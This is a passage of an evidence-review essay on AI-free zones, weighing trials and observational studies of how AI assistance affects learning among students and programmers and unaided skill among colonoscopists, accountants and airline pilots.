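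Debugging may have suffered most because programmers with AI got less practice at it. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the task, against one for those with AI, and more of the errors were specific to Trio. One common mistake was to start an operation without telling the program to wait for it. Fixing that meant understanding a concept that later came up in the quiz. Most programmers with AI had working code the first time they ran it.

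Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
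| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts fixed their own errors and did about as well on the quiz as people without AI. Those who relied on AI for debugging were the slowest and learned the least. Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, so the effort that matters seems to be mental.

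But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how they worked. A curious programmer may ask more questions and also learn more, with or without AI, so telling a less curious one to ask for explanations might not have the same effect.

The trial's conditions also encouraged shortcuts. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat $150, and most had no particular reason to learn Trio. Some of those given AI said they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention. An engineer whose job depended on the library might take more care.

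However, the assistant in Shen and Tamkin's study could only chat. They expect agents, which write and run code with much less human involvement, to harm learning more. Consistent with this, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

Shen and Tamkin had trouble enforcing an AI-free zone in their own research. In the first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, though they had little to gain beyond finishing sooner. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform where they could record participants' screens.

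### Giving up sooner

AI may also affect how long people keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with a GPT-5 chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

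Part of this gap came from a flaw in the design. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that filter without knowing any maths. The second experiment screened everyone with an unaided test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. It was clear again in the third experiment, on reading comprehension, where people who had lost AI skipped 8% of the questions and answered 76% correctly, while the others skipped 1% and answered 89% correctly.

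In the second experiment, about 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. The groups had similar scores on the first test, so the difference probably isn't just due to weaker people asking for answers, though less motivated people may have been more likely to ask for them.

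Deskilling is too strong a word for this. The participants learned fractions as children and can't have lost the ability in a quarter of an hour. They may have been less warmed up, or annoyed that the help had gone, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so unaided work feels harder. This could matter a great deal if it builds up over months, but the experiments tested people immediately, so we can't tell from them whether the effect lasted until the next day.

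*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues, received far more publicity than any of these trials. Its participants wrote essays with or without ChatGPT while the researchers recorded their brain activity. Those using ChatGPT had weaker connectivity between brain regions and more trouble recalling what they had written. But the study had only 54 participants, and just 18 returned for the final session, in which they swapped conditions. Lower brain activity is also unsurprising when a chatbot is doing the writing. The recall result fits the other research, but the brain recordings don't show lasting harm.

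### Trials in which AI helped

Undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont learned more with an ordinary chatbot than without one. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 of them up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, including a ChatGPT account already open on their screens, and about two-thirds of those did. The other half had only the web and the library. All the students then took a short test and came back about a week later for a longer test and a second essay, all without AI.

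Students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than those without it, who averaged 56%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Each gain is about 0.27 standard deviations, which would move a median student to about the 61st percentile. The essays they wrote without AI were also clearer and more relevant to the question, but the improvement in overall quality was not statistically significant.

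Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to cheat on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes calculate that cheating could explain up to a third of the gain on it. The second test is better evidence because it came after a delay and nobody had been using a chatbot minutes earlier.

As in the other trials, people who got AI to do the work seem to have benefited less. Contractor and Reyes classified 49% of AI users as "augmentation" users, who mostly had AI explain things, and 32% as "automation" users, who mostly had it write. The automation users handed in much better essays in the first session, but that advantage was gone a week later. Their test scores also held up less well than the augmentation users' scores, although with so few students this difference is uncertain.

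AI tutors have also done well against human teaching. According to Strömberg and colleagues, first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time from an AI tutor designed by Kestin and colleagues (2025) than from an active-learning class. That is a demanding comparison, because active learning has students solve problems in class instead of just listening. The result does not show how the students would have done if they had worked through the same problems alone, which is the relevant comparison for an AI-free zone.

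*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared maths hints written by ChatGPT with hints written by human tutors and with no help, among 274 people. Those given ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, and those given no help improved by about 2%. The difference between the ChatGPT and human hints could have been chance. ChatGPT wrote the hints, but the learners still had to do the maths.

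Contractor and Reyes combined their estimates with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The effects varied widely. Teacher-guided sessions with a chatbot raised scores by 0.21 to 0.26, and a tutor based on the course textbook raised exam performance by 0.34. Some effects were negative, including the one for the Turkish pupils who used the plain chatbot. An average across such different tools is a poor guide to what would happen if a school simply allowed ChatGPT.

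Few of these experiments tested what people remembered later. Contractor and Reyes count only two others that measured retention, one after a day and one after a week, and both found gains. But Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who used AI for their coursework did worse on a later test.

A more basic problem with larger meta-analyses is that higher scores may reflect only better performance if students still had AI when researchers tested them. Averaging many such studies doesn't show that students learned more. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found that the effects did not vary significantly with the subject, the length of the course, the measuring instrument or the version of the model. That would be reassuring if every study had tested students without AI. To inform decisions about AI-free zones, a meta-analysis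 needs to report the results of unaided tests separately. A single trial with a delayed unaided test is more useful for these decisions than a large average without one.

### Thirty months of homework in China

Experiments lasting an hour or a week can't show never-skilling, because someone who learns less during the experiment may catch up afterwards. Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 in a county in central China for up to 30 months. About 80% of the pupils were using AI by June 2025. The study compared how pupils' results changed after they started using AI with the results of pupils who never used it.

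After six months of AI use, pupils' homework scores had risen by 18% and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The loss in entrance exam scores reached 24% for high school and 18% for university, but only after about two years.

The losses were concentrated among the 81% of AI users who seemed to be outsourcing their homework, finishing it faster than the fastest pupils without AI and still getting high marks. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam results. Losses were larger among younger pupils, boys and high achievers, and they varied by subject, from 27% in social sciences to 9% in Chinese.

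These numbers are startlingly large, perhaps implausibly so. A 20% fall in monthly exam scores amounts to 1.4 standard deviations, which would take an average pupil down to about the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging over many subjects artificially narrows the spread of scores, and that the loss is about half as large by the usual measure. Even that would be huge compared with the median effect of 0.10 standard deviations in a review of 747 trials of educational programmes, which Contractor and Reyes cite.

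The study was also observational, so Strömberg and colleagues have to assume that, without AI, the pupils who took it up would have progressed like those who didn't. A pupil who got a smartphone and started using AI in the same month, for example, might do worse because of games on the phone rather than AI. The two-year figures warrant particular caution because few pupils used AI in 2023. Those with two years' experience by June 2025 were early adopters and may have been unusual in other ways.

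The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size. *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) found that studying with AI displaced other study but left average exam results unchanged. Students who pasted practice questions into the chatbot completed more of them but did worse in the final exam. According to FutureEd, the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* found that students' behaviour changed only when they worked unsupervised on maths problems that are easy to hand to AI.

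The harm may also be shrinking. Among the Chinese pupils, the loss after five months of AI use fell from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025, perhaps because pupils or their teachers were adapting. AI has become much more capable since then, which makes it more useful both for tutoring and for avoiding homework.

### Why the results differ

The students at Middlebury and the pupils in China both used ordinary chatbots as they pleased, with opposite results. The most likely explanation is that AI shortened the time the Chinese pupils spent working but not the time the Middlebury students spent. Middlebury students who finished early had to sit in a virtual waiting room, so they gained little by rushing. Those with AI spent about as long on the task as those without, but spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. The Chinese pupils could stop when their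 homework was done, and AI let them stop about 20 minutes sooner. Contractor and Reyes give the same explanation for the result of their Middlebury trial, and warn that the result does not imply that widespread use of AI would raise learning overall.

Incentives may have mattered too. The Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for correct answers on the unaided tests, while the programmers and the people doing fractions got the same pay regardless of how much they learned. The Chinese pupils had the strongest incentive, an exam that decides whether they go to university, but for many of them it was years away.

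The effect probably also depends on the kind of skill. A student can learn how carbon capture works by reading a good explanation, which AI is very good at providing, but learning to debug takes practice. At Middlebury, AI mostly took over drafting, while the tests asked about facts and mechanisms. AI is most likely to harm learning when it does the task the learner is supposed to be learning.

People can also acquire a flawed skill that looks like real learning, which researchers in medical education call mis-skilling. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical students received misleading explanations from AI. These students diagnosed less accurately than students who received no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. An AI tutor that never gives away the answer is still harmful if its hints are wrong, and beginners are poorly equipped to notice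 the errors.

### A ban, a stage or a different tool?

None of this evidence supports banning AI from education altogether. The Middlebury students would have learned less under a ban, and the Harvard students might have too, if the alternative was an ordinary class. In the Middlebury study, AI hardly helped the lowest-ability students, so they might lose least from a ban.

Redesigning the tool has the most direct evidence behind it, because Bastani and colleagues compared two versions of the same model and found that the one with safeguards did far less harm. But a tutor that gives only hints works as intended only if pupils can't open an ordinary chatbot in another tab. Pupils in the Turkish classrooms couldn't easily do that, whereas the Chinese pupils chose their own tools at home. Liu and colleagues call measures such as tutors that reply with questions "band-aids", because people are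 still tempted to offload their thinking to AI. They would rather AI companies trained their models to take into account what users can do later without AI. Companies may be reluctant to do this, because their products would sometimes seem less helpful than a competitor's chatbot that just answers the question.

The third option is to restrict AI by stage, as Chicago's law school does, with the strictest rules in the first year. The usual argument for this is that using AI well depends on having skills of one's own. Michael Veale made it at UCL, and Belic and Maheshwari (2026) make it in *Reshaping universities to suit the untested AI economy is wrong*, though they still want students to experiment with AI and find its limits. The larger losses among younger Chinese pupils fit this argument. But none of these trials compared students who started without AI and added it later with students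 who did the reverse, so the case for any particular order is still an inference.

The results from the programmers suggest that stage should mean how far someone has got with a particular skill, not how old or senior they are. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, and people without AI did better on the quiz at every level of experience. A rule that covers only first-year students would miss a senior engineer who is a beginner with a new library, or a trainee endoscopist who may be an expert in everything except finding polyps.

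On balance, the evidence favours restricting AI while people practise a skill they will later need for checking AI. They should make the first attempt and fix their own errors without it, preferably under supervision, and can then use it to explain what they didn't understand. For material they mainly need to know about, an ordinary chatbot seems fine, provided they don't use it to study for less time. This restriction is much narrower than most bans and harder to write into a policy. It would also slow some people down. Four of the 26 programmers without AI failed to finish the second program in time, while everyone with AI finished.

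A university could test whether the order in which students work with and without AI affects what they learn. It could randomly assign some sections of a programming course to work without AI for the first half of the year and with it for the second, and the other sections to do the opposite. Months later, it could give all the students an AI-written program with several bugs and compare how many each group finds.

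## Do experts lose skills after working with AI?

Experts already have the skills that a student might fail to acquire, but they risk losing them through disuse, which is called deskilling. To measure it, researchers need to know how well people worked before AI arrived and how well they work without it afterwards, and few workplaces record both. Colonoscopy clinics often do, because they track how often their doctors find abnormalities, so much of the direct evidence comes from them.

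### How doctors find polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the lining of the large bowel for small growths called polyps. The most important are adenomas, which can turn into cancer unless removed. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the percentage of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or die of it.

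During a colonoscopy, polyp-detection software draws a box around anything in the live video that looks like a polyp. It can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to look behind every fold. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 US veterans' facilities that received the software with 97 that did not. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. If the software helps this much, deskilling matters mainly when the software is switched off or misses something.

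### A fall in detection in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the change, to let doctors get used to the software.

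Before the AI software arrived, the doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate on days without AI was 22.4% (145 of 648). Detection fell at all four clinics, and only four of the doctors improved.

Medical researchers often express such a change as an odds ratio. The odds of a detection are the number of procedures with one divided by the number without. They were 226 to 569, or 0.40, before the software and 145 to 503, or 0.29, afterwards, which gives a ratio of 0.73. A ratio of 1 would mean no change. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors, and got a ratio of 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This interval is entirely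 below 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall, but the interval doesn't account for anything the researchers didn't measure.

### What else changed in those months

The clinics' workload changed as well as their software. The number of procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that doctors might have found fewer growths because they were busier or more tired. Budzyń and colleagues attributed the increase in procedures to Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists. The suspension may therefore also have changed the mix of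 patients.

The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have shown whether they were rushing. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap and also found it unclear how the researchers had selected the patients. Each clinic contributed between 197 and 201 procedures to the first period, which is surprisingly even for a count of everyone eligible. If these were samples of about 200 per clinic rather than full counts, the workload rose less than the totals suggest.

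The second group of patients included more men and more people under sedation, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that both should have raised detection. But the group was younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and age matters much more. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detection. The researchers adjusted only for whether patients were under 60 or not, so age may still explain part of their result.

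Deskilling alone also doesn't easily explain the results of the procedures done with AI. In the second period, doctors using the software had a detection rate of 25.3%, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. In an earlier trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these doctors to roughly 34% if nothing else had changed. Their skills may have declined so much that the software couldn't make up for it, but a change in the patients or the pace of work seems at least as likely, and would have lowered detection both with and without AI. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be due to chance.

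Budzyń and colleagues also took these figures to suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the unaided group have often used AI too and may have become worse at working without it. But this can't explain the gain at the veterans' facilities, since Dominitz and colleagues compared them with facilities that had never received the software.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Neither the average number of adenomas per procedure nor the number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, fell significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The first result is weak evidence against such a loss. The average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, but it varies so much between patients that 1,443 procedures were too few to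 rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas did hold steady, at about 0.06 per procedure. That is mildly reassuring, but there were only about 90 of them, so a moderate fall would have been easy to miss.

### Skill or attention?

Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They think doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

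A doctor may miss polyps because they have stopped searching the edges of the screen or because they no longer know what to look for. The effect on the patient is the same, but the remedy differs, because a reminder might restore attention but would not restore lost knowledge.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal that published the Polish study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts the software to spot polyps may spend more effort on exposing the whole lining or deciding what to remove. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. It is a reasonable possibility, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors had improved at anything else.

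Another letter pointed out that the detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancerous and are harder to see. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors agreed that including them might have revealed a larger loss. They also compared their result with the decline of manual skills among airline pilots who rely heavily on automation. But they called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said the field needed rigorous trials to find out whether the effect was real. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, also treats the finding as a signal that needs testing, but many people who cite the study are much less cautious than the researchers who ran it.

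### No clear loss in Norway

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian trial that followed doctors for longer. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors at three clinics, done before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Six of the doctors were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies each, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

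Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before they had the software, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they lost it. Three of these six doctors ended with a higher share than they started with, and three with a lower one.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
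|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Unaided procedures, before and after AI | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma of any size, or cancer | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Second unaided period | While doctors still used AI on other days | After the researchers removed AI |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Later detection without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

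The Norwegian trial doesn't necessarily refute the Polish study, even though its interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69. The Polish estimate is uncertain too, and the two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. A rough calculation from the intervals suggests that if the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. An odds ratio of 0.76, the lower end of the Norwegian interval, would have taken the experienced Norwegian doctors from 28.3% to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues therefore haven't ruled out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

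The Polish study also counted very small adenomas, whereas the Norwegian measure left out polyps under 5 mm. If doctors who are used to AI mainly overlook tiny polyps, that could explain why detection fell in Poland but held steady in Norway, and why the number of advanced adenomas in Poland hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues didn't report adenomas by size, so their results can't confirm this. The Norwegian trial also included patients with inflammatory bowel disease, whom the Polish researchers excluded.

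The experienced Norwegian doctors may not have relied on the software much. Their detection rate didn't rise while they had it, and some doctors in the trial disliked its sound signal. If the experienced doctors largely ignored the software, they were unlikely to become dependent on it.

Neither group of researchers randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. Both compared earlier and later periods, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have affected the results. The Norwegian study included only six experienced doctors, so one doctor's bad spell could noticeably move the average.

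### Doctors still learning

The seven less experienced Norwegian doctors clearly benefited from the software while they had it. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%, an odds ratio of 1.43 with an interval from 1.11 to 1.84. After the researchers removed the software, the doctors returned almost exactly to where they had started, with an odds ratio of 1.03 once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between the doctors. The unadjusted rate in this last phase was 36.3%, which would suggest that the doctors kept more than half of the gain, but three of them did only 56 procedures between them, so the average came mostly from the other four. The adjusted odds ratio makes no allowance for the patients' age, and the patients in the last phase were older, which would tend to raise detection.

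This result could be less reassuring than it seems. The last phase came an average of 17 months after the first, and doctors at this stage are normally expected to improve with practice. If they would have improved without the software, ending where they began might mean it held them back. We can't tell, because there was no group that trained without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures later.

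### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre had installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms. The researchers matched similar patients from the two kinds of room and analysed 4,712 procedures by 53 doctors, a number given in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of procedures before the software arrived kept improving without it, while the others showed no significant change.

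Doctors at this centre seem to have worked with and without AI during the same period, as the Polish doctors did, so switching between the two does not always lower detection. However, over three years, ordinary learning could hide a modest loss. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called the results reassuring but noted that some of the researchers had developed the software.

A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), drew a more worrying conclusion from the same data. Doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, as doctors working with it. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial polyps. Patients were not randomly assigned, however, so the rooms without AI might have had more of the serious cases to begin with. *AI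 colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that cancer detection rates in the much larger American comparison did not differ significantly between facilities with and without the software. But if AI use does change what doctors look for, a steady adenoma detection rate could hide a change in how well they find serious lesions.

### Did the AI-free days protect anyone?

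The Polish clinics had in effect created an unintended AI-free zone. In the second period, the software was off for 648 of the 1,382 procedures (47%). That is far more unaided practice than anyone is likely to propose for a hospital that has bought the software, yet detection in those procedures still fell. The experienced Norwegian doctors, by contrast, used AI throughout the middle phase of their trial and afterwards did about as well as before.

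Van de Sande and colleagues nevertheless recommend scheduled practice with the software off and separate checks of how doctors perform with and without it. The checks are clearly a good idea, because a hospital that records only a doctor's results with AI would not notice a decline in performance without it. The Polish study gives weaker support for the practice. If the fall was due to deskilling, ordinary work with the AI off wasn't enough to prevent it. If it came from the change in patients or workload, the study gives no reason to schedule AI-free days.

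Practice with feedback might preserve skills better than simply working without AI on some days. A doctor who overlooks a polyp during a normal procedure usually doesn't find out, so a day without AI gives doctors practice at searching but little chance to learn from their mistakes. A clinic could record unaided procedures, run the AI on the video afterwards and show doctors what they missed.

### Accountants without their software

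The best-known case outside medicine concerns software much simpler than today's AI. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines a firm whose accountants relied on a program to manage fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, which a company keeps for years while accountants gradually write down their value. When the firm stopped using the program, the accountants struggled to do the work by hand and clients suffered significant disruption, according to UQ SchoolsNet's *AI and skillsets* (2024).

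Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a cycle in which relying on automation makes people complacent, and complacency makes them rely on it more. The accountants paid less attention to what the program was doing and whether its results were right, and to keeping up their own competence. Their managers became complacent too, and while the program worked, neither group had to acknowledge that anything was wrong.

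This case is closer to the ordinary meaning of deskilling than the colonoscopy studies, because the accountants seem to have lost knowledge of how to do the work. A firm can also lose expertise without any individual forgetting anything, if experienced staff leave while the software is running and their replacements have never done the work by hand. But the case study did not test the accountants' skills before the program arrived. Some of their trouble may have come from losing a convenient tool at short notice, which would slow anyone down.

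Rinta-Kahila (2024) recounts that the accounting manager still thought the software was highly beneficial and believed that complacency had caught the team off guard. The manager may have been right, because a program that saves time for years can easily be worth one difficult transition, as long as nothing disastrous happens during it.

Programmers would be a more obvious group to study, now that AI writes so much code. Margondai and colleagues review evidence of deskilling in software engineering, but it consists of programmers' own reports and data that companies collect automatically about how people work. Neither shows what an experienced programmer can still do without AI. Shen and Tamkin did test programmers without AI, but on a library that was new to them, so their trial measured a failure to learn rather than the loss of an old skill.

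### What experts fear

Surveys find more deskilling than measurements do, partly because they ask about worries. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (Marchi and Corbetta, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 118 lung specialists who carry out procedures such as bronchoscopy, in which a doctor examines the airways with a camera. Of these specialists, 73% were concerned that routine use of AI would erode their skills, and 83% that it would keep trainees from developing their own. Most supported AI-free zones, with 84% in favor of AI-free training sessions and 70% in favor of formal rules such as a minimum number of procedures without AI.

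Most of these specialists work in places that still use little AI, so they were predicting a loss of skill rather than reporting one. The researchers also recruited them through professional networks, which may have attracted people interested in the subject. Among 124 endoscopists at the American veterans' facilities, who had used polyp-detection software, only a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

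Experience may have reassured the endoscopists, or they may have been answering a narrower question. They may also have become worse without noticing, as the accountants apparently did. So how much experts worry about losing skills is not evidence of whether they have lost them.

The veterans' health service has since decided to buy the software for all its facilities, which do about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. Dominitz and colleagues say the effect on doctors' unaided skills "remains undetermined". Once every facility has the software, the service can measure that effect only by having doctors do some colonoscopies without it.

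### How quickly does skill come back?

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Budzyń and colleagues tested Polish doctors who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. An effect that fades after AI is removed could therefore explain why only the Polish doctors did worse. This is plausible if the problem was attention. But the Norwegian researchers never found a loss among the experienced doctors, so they couldn't show that one faded. They also combined all the procedures in the last phase, an average of 174 for each experienced doctor, so a dip that lasted for only the first ten or so would barely have shown.

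The accountants did eventually recover. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) describe the various strategies that employees and a company used to cope with losing fixed-asset software. The employees had worked without such a program before or could learn from people who had. Recovery might be much harder at a firm whose staff had all started with the software. We can't infer from one company how long recovery takes elsewhere.

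Even a quick recovery of skills helps only if people know they need it. A clinic that plans to remove its software can give doctors a week of practice first. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, told the Science Media Centre that AI support might disappear suddenly, for example in a cyber-attack, and then the first patients would get worse care while doctors relearned their skills. The problem is worse when the software is running normally and misses a polyp, because the doctor has no warning to search as carefully as before.

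## What happened where machine-free practice has been kept for decades?

The colonoscopy studies cover months or a few years. Airline pilots have worked with autopilots and flight computers for much longer, and chess players have trained against computers since the late 1970s. Both still do some of their work without the machine, because a regulator or the rules of the game require it. These practices are the nearest thing to a long-run test of AI-free zones, though nobody set them up as experiments.

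### What regulators ask of pilots

On a modern airliner, the autopilot and autothrottle work the controls, and a flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position and follows the route. Even when pilots fly by hand, a display called the flight director usually shows them which way to steer. Most hand-flying happens during take-off and landing.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, because flight data had shown "an increase in manual handling errors", according to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*. It urged them again four years later, according to Werfelman's *Maintaining Manual Skills* (2017). The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals at least periodically, and perhaps an entire flight, with the captain deciding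 when conditions are suitable.

This advice isn't binding. The regulator also warns airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, without scientific evidence for the number. So even the aviation regulator doesn't claim to know how much unaided practice is enough.

European airlines differ widely in how much they let pilots fly manually. EASA (2025), the European Union's aviation safety agency, revised its bulletin on manual flying in June 2025. According to EASA, some airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. Comparing pilots from the two kinds of airline could help show how much practice matters.

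The regular checks, by contrast, are compulsory. An American airline captain must pass a proficiency check every 12 months and must have taken either a check or an approved simulator course within the past six months, according to LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*. Under the federal regulations on eCFR, pilots who miss the required training or checks become unqualified until they retrain. Required hand-flown exercises include taking off with a simulated engine failure, recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings. But the FAA concedes that pilots know many of these exercises in advance, so passing may not reflect their underlying skill, and it recommends adding surprises.

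### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which skills pilots keep by putting 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and taking away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, almost three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer.

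The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, although only two said they ever practised with the autopilot and flight director both off. When they arrived at the airport without these aids, they missed 15% of their speed targets by more than 10 knots, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They had more trouble with missed approaches, in which a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. They missed 38% of their speed targets in one of the two hand-flying conditions and 6% in the other, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which was worse.

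Casner and colleagues then had the pilots navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. All but one could still tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it. But seven misjudged the point where they should have abandoned the landing by at least two nautical miles, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot finished without a significant error. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but didn't keep checking where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this mentally was "flat-out intellectual work".

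The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made three instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong. But when the altimeter lagged, five of the 16 never checked the other altimeters in the cockpit, which were working, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off at least four times.

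The instrument failures are the part of the study most similar to overseeing AI. Many pilots noticed a suspicious reading and followed it anyway, though they could easily have checked a second instrument. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling readings in airline training did no better, possibly because the training covers only a few familiar failures.

An experiment published in 1971 and cited by Casner and colleagues found the same contrast between physical and mental skills. Pilots who had stopped flying for four months could still handle the controls but were significantly worse at recalling procedures, visualising their position and recognising abnormal situations. AI-free zones are usually meant to preserve mental skills like these, so the pilots' retained physical skills give little reason to expect that programmers or judges would keep their mental ones.

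However, nobody had tested the 747 pilots before they moved to automated aircraft. All of them had learned to navigate by beacon, but they may never have been as good at it as the researchers expected. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the sessions made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots might keep their navigation skills by actively following what the computer does. That is plausible, but some of these pilots may have been less attentive whatever equipment they flew with.

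### Does hand-flying really survive?

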